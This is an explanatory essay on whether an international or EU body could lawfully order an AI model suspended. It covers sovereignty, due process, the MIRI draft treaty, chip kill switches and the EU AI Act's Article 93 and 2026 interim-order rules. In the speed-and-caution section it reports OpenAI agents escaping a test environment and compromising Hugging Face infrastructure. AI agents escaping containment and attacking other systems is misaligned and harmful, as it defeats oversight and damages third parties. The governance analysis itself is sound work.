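# Emergency powers of a supranational AI regulator: sovereignty and due process

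## What a supranational emergency order is and why it is disputed

A supranational emergency order over artificial intelligence (AI) is an instruction from an international body to stop training, running or selling an AI model at once, before anyone has finished investigating whether it is dangerous. No global body can issue one. The European Commission has held a power over AI models within the European Union since August 2026, and older international regimes include emergency powers over banking, sanctions, chemical weapons and the deep seabed. The open question is whether a wider body could hold such a power over AI without breaching its member states' constitutions or the rights of the companies it orders to stop.

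A supranational body is an international body whose decisions can bind member states, or persons inside them, without new consent from each state. Most international organisations make recommendations, which each government may follow or ignore. A suspension order is a binding instruction to stop training, running or selling an AI model for a time. An emergency power is authority to issue such an order at once, before the normal investigation and hearing are complete. A regulator that suspends a model for a month after a full hearing is using its ordinary powers, which few lawyers would find remarkable. The dispute is about an outside body suspending a model before it has fully heard the company.

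### Whom the body can bind

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies, sorts them by function into seven models, which range from scientific consensus-building to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. For an argument about sovereignty, a coarser division is more useful: bodies that can bind nobody, those that can bind only states, and those that can bind companies as well.

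The United Nations already has an advisory body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It consists of 40 experts, whom the United Nations describes as an early-warning system, and their assessments feed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental forum. The model for such panels is the UN's climate science panel, whose motto, as quoted in *International AI Institutions*, ends "never policy-prescriptive". If the AI panel concluded that a model was dangerous, no government would have to act on the finding and no developer would have to switch the model off.

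A body that binds states has more force, but it can act only through governments. When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions, for example, member states must carry them out with their own laws and officials. An AI agency that worked this way would direct a government to stop the developer. If the government refused, it would breach international law, but the model would keep running. Going through a national government takes time. It also gives the developer a familiar authority to challenge, because a national body must sign the order that closes the service, and a national court can review that body's actions.

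When a supranational body can bind companies directly, its orders don't have to pass through a member state. The Commission has this kind of power over AI models because it addresses the developer itself. A related legal idea is direct effect, which lets an international or EU rule operate in national courts without a national law repeating it. A shorter path from the agency to the developer makes the stop faster but gives the member state less say in it.

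### A 30-day order

Suppose that a group of states has set up an international agency by treaty, and that a developer in one member state offers a widely used AI model. The agency's evaluators report that users can remove the model's safeguards and get working help with attacks on computer networks. The agency orders the developer to stop answering users' requests with the model for 30 days, starting immediately. The developer says the evidence is wrong because the evaluators tested a version that never went on sale.

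On the first day, nobody outside the two organisations can tell which side is right. The agency has not yet decided whether the developer broke any rule, so its order is an interim measure, a temporary order that a regulator makes before reaching that decision. The developer's quickest remedy would be interim relief, a temporary court order that suspends the regulator's decision while a challenge to it is heard. If the court takes more than 30 days to rule, the agency's order will already have lapsed, and the developer's customers may have moved to a rival.

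### Three sovereignty objections

Sovereignty is a state's final legal authority over its territory, including the authority to decide which outside rules bind it. A state uses that authority when it signs a treaty, so the objection that an international order "violates sovereignty" needs to be more specific. People who object on this ground usually mean one of three things, each with a different remedy.

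One complaint is that the member state in the hypothetical ratified the treaty but never consented to this order against this company, and its delegate may even have voted against it. Defenders of the agency can reply that all delegated power works like this. A national parliament consents in advance to a banking regulator and never sees most of the regulator's decisions. The two sides then disagree about how specific the advance consent has to be. A parliament knows what it is accepting or rejecting if the treaty fixes the trigger, the models it covers and a maximum of 30 days. If the treaty instead authorises "all necessary measures", the parliament would be accepting powers that nobody has yet imagined, over a technology that changes within months.

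The constitutional objection applies even when a state has fully consented to the treaty, because a government cannot give away by treaty what its constitution forbids it to give away. If the constitution allows only an authority acting under a national statute to close a business, or guarantees every business access to a judge, ratifying the treaty does not by itself remove the obstacle. The state can amend its constitution, or the treaty's drafters can build the missing safeguards into the agency. Some courts apply a test of equivalent protection, deferring to an international body only while it protects rights about as well as they would. Under that test, whether the agency's orders have any force inside the country depends on the agency's procedures, so the sovereignty question becomes largely a question about due process.

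The third objection is about security, and better procedures do little to resolve it. Governments have begun to rely on the models that an agency would want to stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the US government. An outside order to suspend such a model would disable part of a state's defences, and the state's rivals may have a vote in the agency that makes the decision. Negotiators could exempt government use, but the states that built the most capable models would then keep running them, and the other members might find that worse than having no agency.

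That last objection comes most naturally to the few states that host leading developers, since a country that only buys access has little control to lose. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the switch should be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A national switch like this would protect Barbados from a model that Barbadians use, but not from one that somebody abroad turns against a Barbadian bank. To stop such an attack, a small state needs someone with authority where the model runs, so an international agency might give it more say over its own security than it has now.

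### What the company is owed

Due process means the procedural protections owed to a person whom the state burdens. It has four parts:

- notice, so that the developer knows what it must stop, and when;
- reasons, so that it knows which findings to dispute;
- a hearing, at which it can answer them;
- review by an independent judge, who can set the order aside.

An emergency power by definition postpones the hearing. The agency can still give notice and issue a short statement of reasons with the order, but giving reasons is difficult in AI cases. Explaining exactly how users defeat a model's safeguards would show others how to do it, so the agency will want to keep part of its evidence confidential. But the developer in the hypothetical cannot show that the evaluators tested the wrong version unless it learns which version they tested. Judicial review poses a different problem. Due process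 developed as a set of duties that a state owes to people under its power, and an international agency is not a state. International organisations commonly enjoy immunity from suit in national courts, so a developer that would have an obvious defendant at home may have none when an international agency issues the order.

### Speed and caution

Perez begins with a simpler stopping device, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. The argument for speed is that the same failure can happen with AI, where more is at stake. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another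 AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A procedure that takes several weeks before anyone may act is useless against such events. People also don't often step in unprompted. Of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, 972 involved no stop at all, and in 506 of those the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. The figure of 506 depends partly on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, however, the missing piece was technical in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent, and a faster legal order would have achieved nothing in those 30.

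An emergency order can do harm if it is mistaken, and the risk of a mistake is greater because the agency acts when it knows least and has heard only from its own evaluators. Experts can disagree in good faith about what a model makes possible, as they did when Anthropic disputed the evidence behind a US government order of June 2026 that led it to withdraw two models. A mistaken order also harms customers who have built the model into their own products, some of which may be defensive, because they lose access the same day. An order from a global agency could close every market, where a national order closes only one, and no second regulator would be left to reach a different view. The members that control an emergency power may also be tempted to misuse it, since some of them will have developers of their own who compete with the company under the order.

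### Where matters stand in late 2026

Existing law contains very little of this. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including national and regional laws, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on AI. This count is broad because it includes duties on companies to stop their own systems and requirements to build in a means of stopping, as well as powers for public authorities. The seven include none of the survey's three international instruments, which are the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the G7's code of conduct and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

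Only one binding provision in the set covers general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and serve as components in many products. It gives the power to the Commission, whose AI Office enforces the Act's rules on such models and is the closest existing equivalent to the agency in the hypothetical. Perez does not present the forty as exhaustive, and the set excludes general powers that a government might use against an AI company, such as export controls. The United States has no federal statute that creates a dedicated power to halt an AI model, and a bill to create one, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached the House of Representatives only in July 2026. A treaty with an emergency power would therefore require the United States to accept an international version of a power that Congress has not yet created in domestic law.

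Political interest has grown much faster than the law. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In the same month, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, signed a joint statement on frontier models, the most capable ones (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan or India.

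The third request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is that UN member states "explore" creating a body that would write standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker power than stopping a company. Ursula von der Leyen signed the statement for the European Commission, which can already take stronger action than that against a developer in its own market.

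On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and he repeated the call for independent oversight at the Security Council the next day. "Oversight" could in principle cover a power to suspend, but the listed elements do not include one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

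## The stopping powers proposed for a global AI body

Researchers and campaigners have gone further than the Secretary-General by proposing international bodies that could order AI work to stop. The most complete legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Member states would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and might keep the halt in place for decades. The draft's emergency powers supplement this standing ban.

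### How the MIRI draft would stop a training run

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. The Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring, under a Director-General whom the council appoints and can recall.

The ban is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, at the facility, before it starts. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. The ban would cover training that AI companies already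 do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Article IV gives the technical body a power close to the suspension order in the 30-day example. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed". It can do this without a prior vote by states or a finding that the developer broke a rule. The draft does not define "worrisome" or limit how long a pause can last.

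The draft does include a 30-day limit, but it applies to changes in the rules. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. One official could therefore make a lawful training run unlawful overnight in every member state. The argument for acting this fast is that developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, with the amount falling threefold annually according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a limit that was safe when negotiators chose it would soon be too high.

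Article VII covers more than training. If the technical body concludes that its methods cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must power them off, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. Any service running on those chips then stops. The permitted methods of control include remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable the chips itself.

| Power in the draft | Trigger | Who decides | Who can block it | Who carries it out |
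|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of approval | A planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | US or Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | Nobody named | The developer, by not starting |
| Pause order | Worrying capabilities or behaviour during a run | Technical body | Either council member | Not specified |
| Emergency rule change | A security risk from waiting | Director-General | Either council member after 30 days; unclear before | Member states |
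| Power-off | No reliable way to verify how chips are used | Technical body | Either council member | Chip operators, with inspectors checking |
| Protective action | Credible evidence of forbidden development | Any member state | Nobody beforehand | The state that decides |

Two clauses in the draft seem to conflict over whether a council member can block an emergency rule change. Each member "has veto power over decisions by the CTB", the technical body, which suggests that Washington or Beijing could cancel a change on its first day. But the emergency clause provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days". If the veto prevails, the Director-General can act quickly only when both governments are willing to let the change stand. Otherwise, both have accepted a month of rules that they cannot stop. Negotiators would have to decide which clause prevails, because that determines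 whether the draft contains a true emergency power over its strongest members.

Protective actions, the most drastic measure in the table, range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft reserves them for emergencies or for cases where sanctions and other pressure have failed. The state that acts must publish its reasons at the outset or as soon as security permits.

None of these powers fits the 30-day example well, because the developer is selling a finished model and the pause order covers training. Scher and colleagues deliberately let people keep running existing models, because controlling their use would require "more invasive measures". In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By July 2026, the use of AI to speed up AI research had become a central worry. More than 1,300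 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI systems, according to IFP, a US think tank. A treaty drafted today would probably need an order that covers both training and running models, which would interrupt service to paying customers.

### What companies get

The draft places its obligations on states. Each state promises to keep "any entity within its jurisdiction" inside the limits, and must use its own laws and officials to restrain companies. Companies can keep ownership of their chips, although they may have to move small clusters into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from a training facility, and the technical body must protect commercial secrets.

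A company can also ask which research is restricted. Under Article VIII, the division that controls research must clarify this "in response to requests from researchers or organizations", and it can change what is restricted after such a request. This helps a laboratory plan its next project, but it does little for a developer whose run the technical body has already paused.

The draft gives that developer no notice period, no right to reasons, no hearing and no appeal. Article XI allows "any Party", meaning a member state, to raise a concern, which the other state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. A company would have to persuade its government to complain for it. Even then the procedure fits badly, because Scher and colleagues designed it for complaints between states and included no way to contest an order of the technical body. The technical body may give member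 states a summary of its test results on a model, but the developer has no right to see the results. The company in the 30-day example, which believed that evaluators had tested the wrong version, would have no guaranteed way to find out whether they had.

Under Article II of the draft, unauthorised development above the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer that miscounted its operations would fall under the same assumption as one running a secret project, and the draft has no procedure for proving the mistake.

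Article IX leaves penalties to a national agency acting under national statutes, so a company might contest a fine in its own courts, but the international decision to stop the run would go unreviewed. Supporters could point to the national courts and argue that an arms-control treaty is the wrong place to look for a company's rights. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their structure from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, in which governments are the main actors. In AI, however, a private firm will often have the most to lose from a mistaken order.

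### What a veto protects

Suppose the technical body pauses two training runs on the same day for the same reason, one in France and one in the United States. The US government can veto the order against its own developer, so it keeps the final say over what happens on its territory. France signed the same treaty but has no seat on the Executive Council and therefore no veto, so its developer stays paused unless the US or Chinese government intervenes.

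France's position is even weaker when the rules change. Amendments take effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council" and bind the other members without their agreement. The council may invite selected states to join its debates, but they cannot vote. This strengthens the objection about advance consent, because the French parliament would be ratifying a text that two foreign governments could later rewrite. If France disliked the new version, its remaining protection would be to leave.

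The veto would only partly protect the great powers that hold it, because each one's main rival could still refuse to approve training on that power's territory. For example, Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve a medium-sized run in Texas, and the United States could not use its veto to override them, since the veto applies to the technical body's decisions. The United States also could not lift the ban on large runs by itself.

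The rule of consensus also makes it hard to act against a council member that cheats. All members must consent before the council can order a short-notice inspection or find that a state has violated the agreement. No article excludes the accused state from the decision, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Shenzhen. The other side would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, protective action. After an attack, the council would review whether it was necessary and proportionate, but an attacker that sat on the council could block a finding against itself. A veto can thus leave the two strongest states to settle a dispute by threats instead of through the council.

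Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where power over AI already lies. No agreement would work without both countries, and a council with two members can decide faster than one with thirty. They leave room for more members, particularly states with leverage over AI development. Each added veto would protect another state's sovereignty, but it could also stop the agency from acting in an emergency. Abolishing the veto would put France and the United States on equal terms but remove one of the main reasons for the United States and China to join.

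### Licences, pauses and a narrow core

PauseAI, a campaign group, favours an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve large training runs and new deployments in advance. Such a licensing system reduces the need for emergency orders, because developers cannot proceed without approval. Unlike a pause order, however, it delays developers whenever the agency does nothing, so appeals would have to cover failures to decide as well as refusals.

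*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which auditors would examine models, information security and company governance once development passed a set amount of computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Crossing the computation limit would therefore trigger an audit rather than a ban, as crossing MIRI's upper limit does. A developer could calculate in advance whether it would be audited, but it could not know what an institute would consider unacceptable. The network would also need a voting rule to settle disagreements, such as when the British institute wants a pause and the Japanese institute sees no danger.

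Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Because their approach covers deployment, it is closer to the 30-day example than MIRI's pause order is. Independent audits would also improve the evidence behind an order, because a company can dispute an auditor's record of which model version was examined, which it can hardly do with an intelligence report it never sees.

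The least intrusive design comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) divides governance into three layers. The first is a small binding core that covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second, states cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports. In the third, they keep full discretion over everything else, including deployment rules and industrial policy. The binding core would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and had shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That compute threshold is a hundred to a thousand times MIRI's ceiling.

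Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, each country kept control of most of its own banking rules, but governments agreed on shared requirements for any bank that could set off a worldwide crisis if it collapsed. Regulators identify those banks by their size and by judging how far other institutions depend on them. The AI version similarly combines a number with a test of capability, and the UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The design preserves sovereignty mainly by leaving out the hardest power, that of ordering a particular system to stop, so it needs neither a veto nor an appeal against such an order. If a system above the threshold became dangerous, governments would still have to decide who could halt it.

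Stauffacher pays more attention than Scher and colleagues to what states without leading AI companies would receive in return. He argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the states that already have the technology seem to be keeping it from others. He would therefore link the rules to funded help with computing power and with adapting open models. The MIRI draft also rewards membership, but mainly by denying outsiders the same benefits. Members can buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while sales to non-members face a presumption of refusal. Access would give a country without a veto something in return for its loss of control, but no say over a pause order.

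### Keys to each other's chips

All these designs depend on somebody obeying. Some researchers would instead build the power to stop into the hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an earlier proposal in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues sketch two versions in their notes on withdrawal. In one, American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. In the other, manufacturers build locks into new AI chips so that the chips work only while several countries keep renewing their approval.

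If every holder must renew a key, any one state can cause a stop by refusing, whereas a single state's refusal on the Executive Council can prevent one. A country that cheated could not keep its machines running by ignoring a ruling or blocking an inspection. But a country could also lose its AI services because of a quarrel over trade or territory. The company running the chips might learn of the decision only when they stopped working, and there might be no written order to challenge. Requiring the consent of, say, three out of five key holders would prevent a single state from causing a shutdown, but it would also let a group of friendly states protect one another.

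The technology is not ready for that much trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that could sit beside an AI chip and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Its casing would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but warned that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. Scher and colleagues mention shared switches and locks only as options, although the remote deactivation allowed by Article VII would give the Executive Council a similar power.

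Finke assumes that no such keys exist. A state that broke the agreement would face sanctions or diplomatic pressure, and states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Sovereignty is then a practical matter as well as a legal one, because a government left with too little control is more likely to break the agreement, and the other members have no switch to use in response. Finke therefore ranks preserving sovereignty second among four criteria for relaxing an agreement's limits, behind only an accurate measure of whether the danger has passed. For the same reason, he is wary of letting a council of experts decide when to lift the limits, since governments may weigh the risks differently and see the council's verdict as a loss of control.

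He recommends starting with a fixed period of restrictions. The states would create an organisation at the outset to specify the conditions for safe development once that period ends, and a member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and the departing state must also give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. They describe withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty", but few governments with a large AI industry could accept those terms.

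A right to leave matters most to members without a veto, because they can use it in place of one. It does almost nothing for a company under a 30-day order, because the order would expire three months before even Finke's shorter notice period ended.

### Agreement before a crisis

The main political objection to these plans is that the leading states will not agree to them before a crisis, an argument that Chatham House, the London policy institute, developed in March 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, gives one reason it may not appear. Rivals can both gain from warning each other about their progress if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring. A veto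 doesn't solve that problem, because inspectors would still reveal how far ahead the leader was.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual agreement. Consent obtained under this threat would still count under the treaty, but it would be a weak basis for an agency whose orders depend on continued cooperation.

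Others think the incentives already favour restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. Both arguments are much weaker if either government believes it could win outright with another year of unrestricted work, and a voting rule cannot change that belief.

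MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts that it might take a crisis or a near miss to move governments, and sets out steps they could take before then. The United States and China would first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Later, they would test ways of verifying limits before making any limits binding. IFP likewise recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, to allow closer cooperation later. Governments might accept these early steps now because none of them gives an international body the power to stop anything.

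Waiting for a crisis would affect the treaty's content as well as its date. Governments negotiating after a disaster would want a text within weeks and would probably start from existing drafts. The most complete draft has detailed rules for counting chips and approving inspectors, but it doesn't provide a hearing for a company ordered to stop. Governments could add one before a crisis without the United States or China conceding anything on who holds the veto.

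## The European Commission's power to suspend an AI model

The European Union already has a working version of the power that these treaties would create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to take a general-purpose AI model off the market in all 27 member states. Its ordinary power comes from the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has also had a faster emergency power, which it created in its own regulation, though it may not have had the authority to do so. A company under an emergency order has fewer written protections than a company facing a fine.

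### A request backed by fines

The European Commission's *Article 93*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the current wording of the ordinary power. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission "may request" that a developer meet its general duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation, or that it restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the article, includes the Act's definition of a systemic risk as a danger that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models, significantly affects the EU market or matters such as public health and security, and can spread widely through the products that use those models.

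Only the measures against systemic risk depend on an evaluation. A withdrawal harms the developer far more, yet it need only be "necessary and appropriate", and the Act sets no standard of evidence for it. EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate, so the Commission would still have to show that a milder step would not work.

The Commission would probably want test results before suspending a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also contains the emergency power, sets out the details.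 Evaluators can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality. The developer in the 30-day example, whose whole defence is that the evaluators tested the wrong version, might then have no record of its own to show which version they used.

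Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 measure, even though Article 93 uses the word "request". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

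A fine cannot stop a model quickly, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. A defiant company could keep selling the model in the meantime. Daily penalties would put more pressure on the company. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on setting the amount, but it lists only fines as penalties the Commission may impose.

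Article 93 also allows a settlement. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that commitment binding. The company in the example might offer to block questions about attacking networks while it repaired its safeguards. Its other customers would keep their service, and the Commission could hold the company to its offer without proving that anyone broke a rule.

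### The emergency order

Article 5(3) of the 2026 regulation is closer to a true emergency power. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its other enforcement powers over these models. It allows the Commission to order interim measures against a developer, including an order that keeps a model off the market, on three conditions:

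- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine;
- the matter is urgent, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
- the evidence supports a prima facie finding, meaning a conclusion on first examination, that the developer has infringed the Act.

The urgency condition is broad because the Act's opening article, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection alongside health and safety. The Commission could therefore treat a model that spreads large amounts of false material during an election as an emergency, even if nobody is in physical danger.

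The Commission's power is considerably narrower because it requires a prima facie infringement as well as danger. Suppose the developer in the example had tested its safeguards thoroughly, reported the results and fixed every weakness it found, and a user then discovered a new way round them. The model would be just as dangerous as if the developer had been careless, but the Commission would struggle to identify a duty the developer had broken. It would have to rely on an Article 93 request, which needs no infringement. MIRI's pause order would not have this problem, because danger alone triggers it.

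Interim measures normally protect the outcome of a case already under way, so it is odd that Article 5(3) allows them only "before opening proceedings". Read literally, the article would not let the Commission impose them if evidence of an urgent danger emerged a week after it had opened a case.

The article does not limit how long an order can last. The Commission does not have to set an end date, review the order or open proceedings within a fixed time. Article 6 of the regulation provides for a decision to close proceedings, but only those the Commission has opened, so an order that never led to proceedings would have no obvious end. Since 2003, EU competition law has required interim orders to run for a specified period, and the 2022 law on large online platforms does the same. The Commission has long experience of EU competition law, so the omission is hard to explain as an oversight.

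Article 5(3) does not mention member states either. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it need not consult the AI Board or warn the developer's home government before ordering a suspension. However, it must give notice before restricting some AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Before the Office restricts one of these systems, it must notify the authority responsible for each national market affected.

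The regulation, including Article 101, also sets no penalty for disobeying an interim order. The Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement. It could also repeat the instruction as an Article 93 request, which it can enforce with a fine, but the emergency order would then have added little except speed.

### Protections that begin with the preliminary findings

The regulation gives much more detailed protections to a company that faces a fine. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence-only annexes. The March 2026 draft allowed at least 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). After a four-week public consultation, the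 Commission added a week but kept the page limit. It also kept almost the same wording for the emergency power and did not add a time limit to it.

The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, although the Commission may first black out business secrets and other confidential information. The complete file normally goes only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance. They may not work for the developer or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer, or with another firm in the same market, during the investigation or the three years after it, both sides must inform the Commission.

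This arrangement comes from competition cases, where the secrets in the file are often prices and contracts that an outside economist can analyse alone. A dispute about an AI model may depend on details that only the company's engineers know. For example, an outside expert reading a log of the evaluators' tests might not realise that a certain setting existed only in an unreleased version. The adviser has one week to ask for a version that the company's own staff can read, and the Commission will agree only if the company cannot defend itself properly without it. Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel remain confidential, but the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

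These rights come too late for a developer under an interim order. Article 7 gives a developer 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that precede a fine, and Article 8 expressly bars access to the file before those findings. An interim order comes earlier, before the case has opened. Even if the Commission opened proceedings and sent its findings on the first day of a 30-day suspension, a developer that used its full 21 days would leave the Commission nine days to consider the answer. In practice, the findings would probably follow months of investigation, during which the model would be off the market and the developer would have no right to see the file.

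In a related objection, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, said that a company could not contest the terms of access to its model for an evaluation before it had to comply. It relied on Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but has no procedure for contesting the terms beforehand.

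### How much Article 94 repairs

Article 94 of the AI Act fills part of this gap (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). It gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on removing unsafe products from sale. Article 18 protects the businesses that sell those products. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, send it to the business without delay and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the business at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If urgency makes that impossible, it must hear the business as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

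The case for applying this to interim orders is strong. An implementing regulation ranks below the AI Act, so the Commission cannot use it to remove a right that the Act grants. SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Act ties the Commission's enforcement role to "the procedural guarantees under Article 94". The wording of the emergency power also supports this reading. Its reference to urgency, "safety requirements" and "other grounds relating to the public interest" closely follows the exception in Article 18 that lets an authority act before hearing the company. The Commission seems to have written its emergency power with that exception in mind, and the exception requires the authority to hear the company afterwards.

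The developer in the example should therefore receive reasons with the order and a hearing soon after. Neither the hearing nor the review would have a fixed date, because "as soon as possible" and "promptly" leave the timing to the Commission. Article 18 also gives the developer no right to see the file, and a company that knows the grounds but not the evidence may be unable to show that the evaluators tested the wrong version. The article sets no maximum duration for the suspension either, although a prompt review would at least force the Commission to reconsider.

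| | Article 93 request | Interim order | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | Necessity, plus an evaluation for measures against systemic risk | Urgency and a prima facie infringement | An intentional or negligent breach |
| When the developer can reply | At least 10 working days beforehand, unless too urgent | Usually afterwards, as soon as possible | At least 21 days, before the decision |
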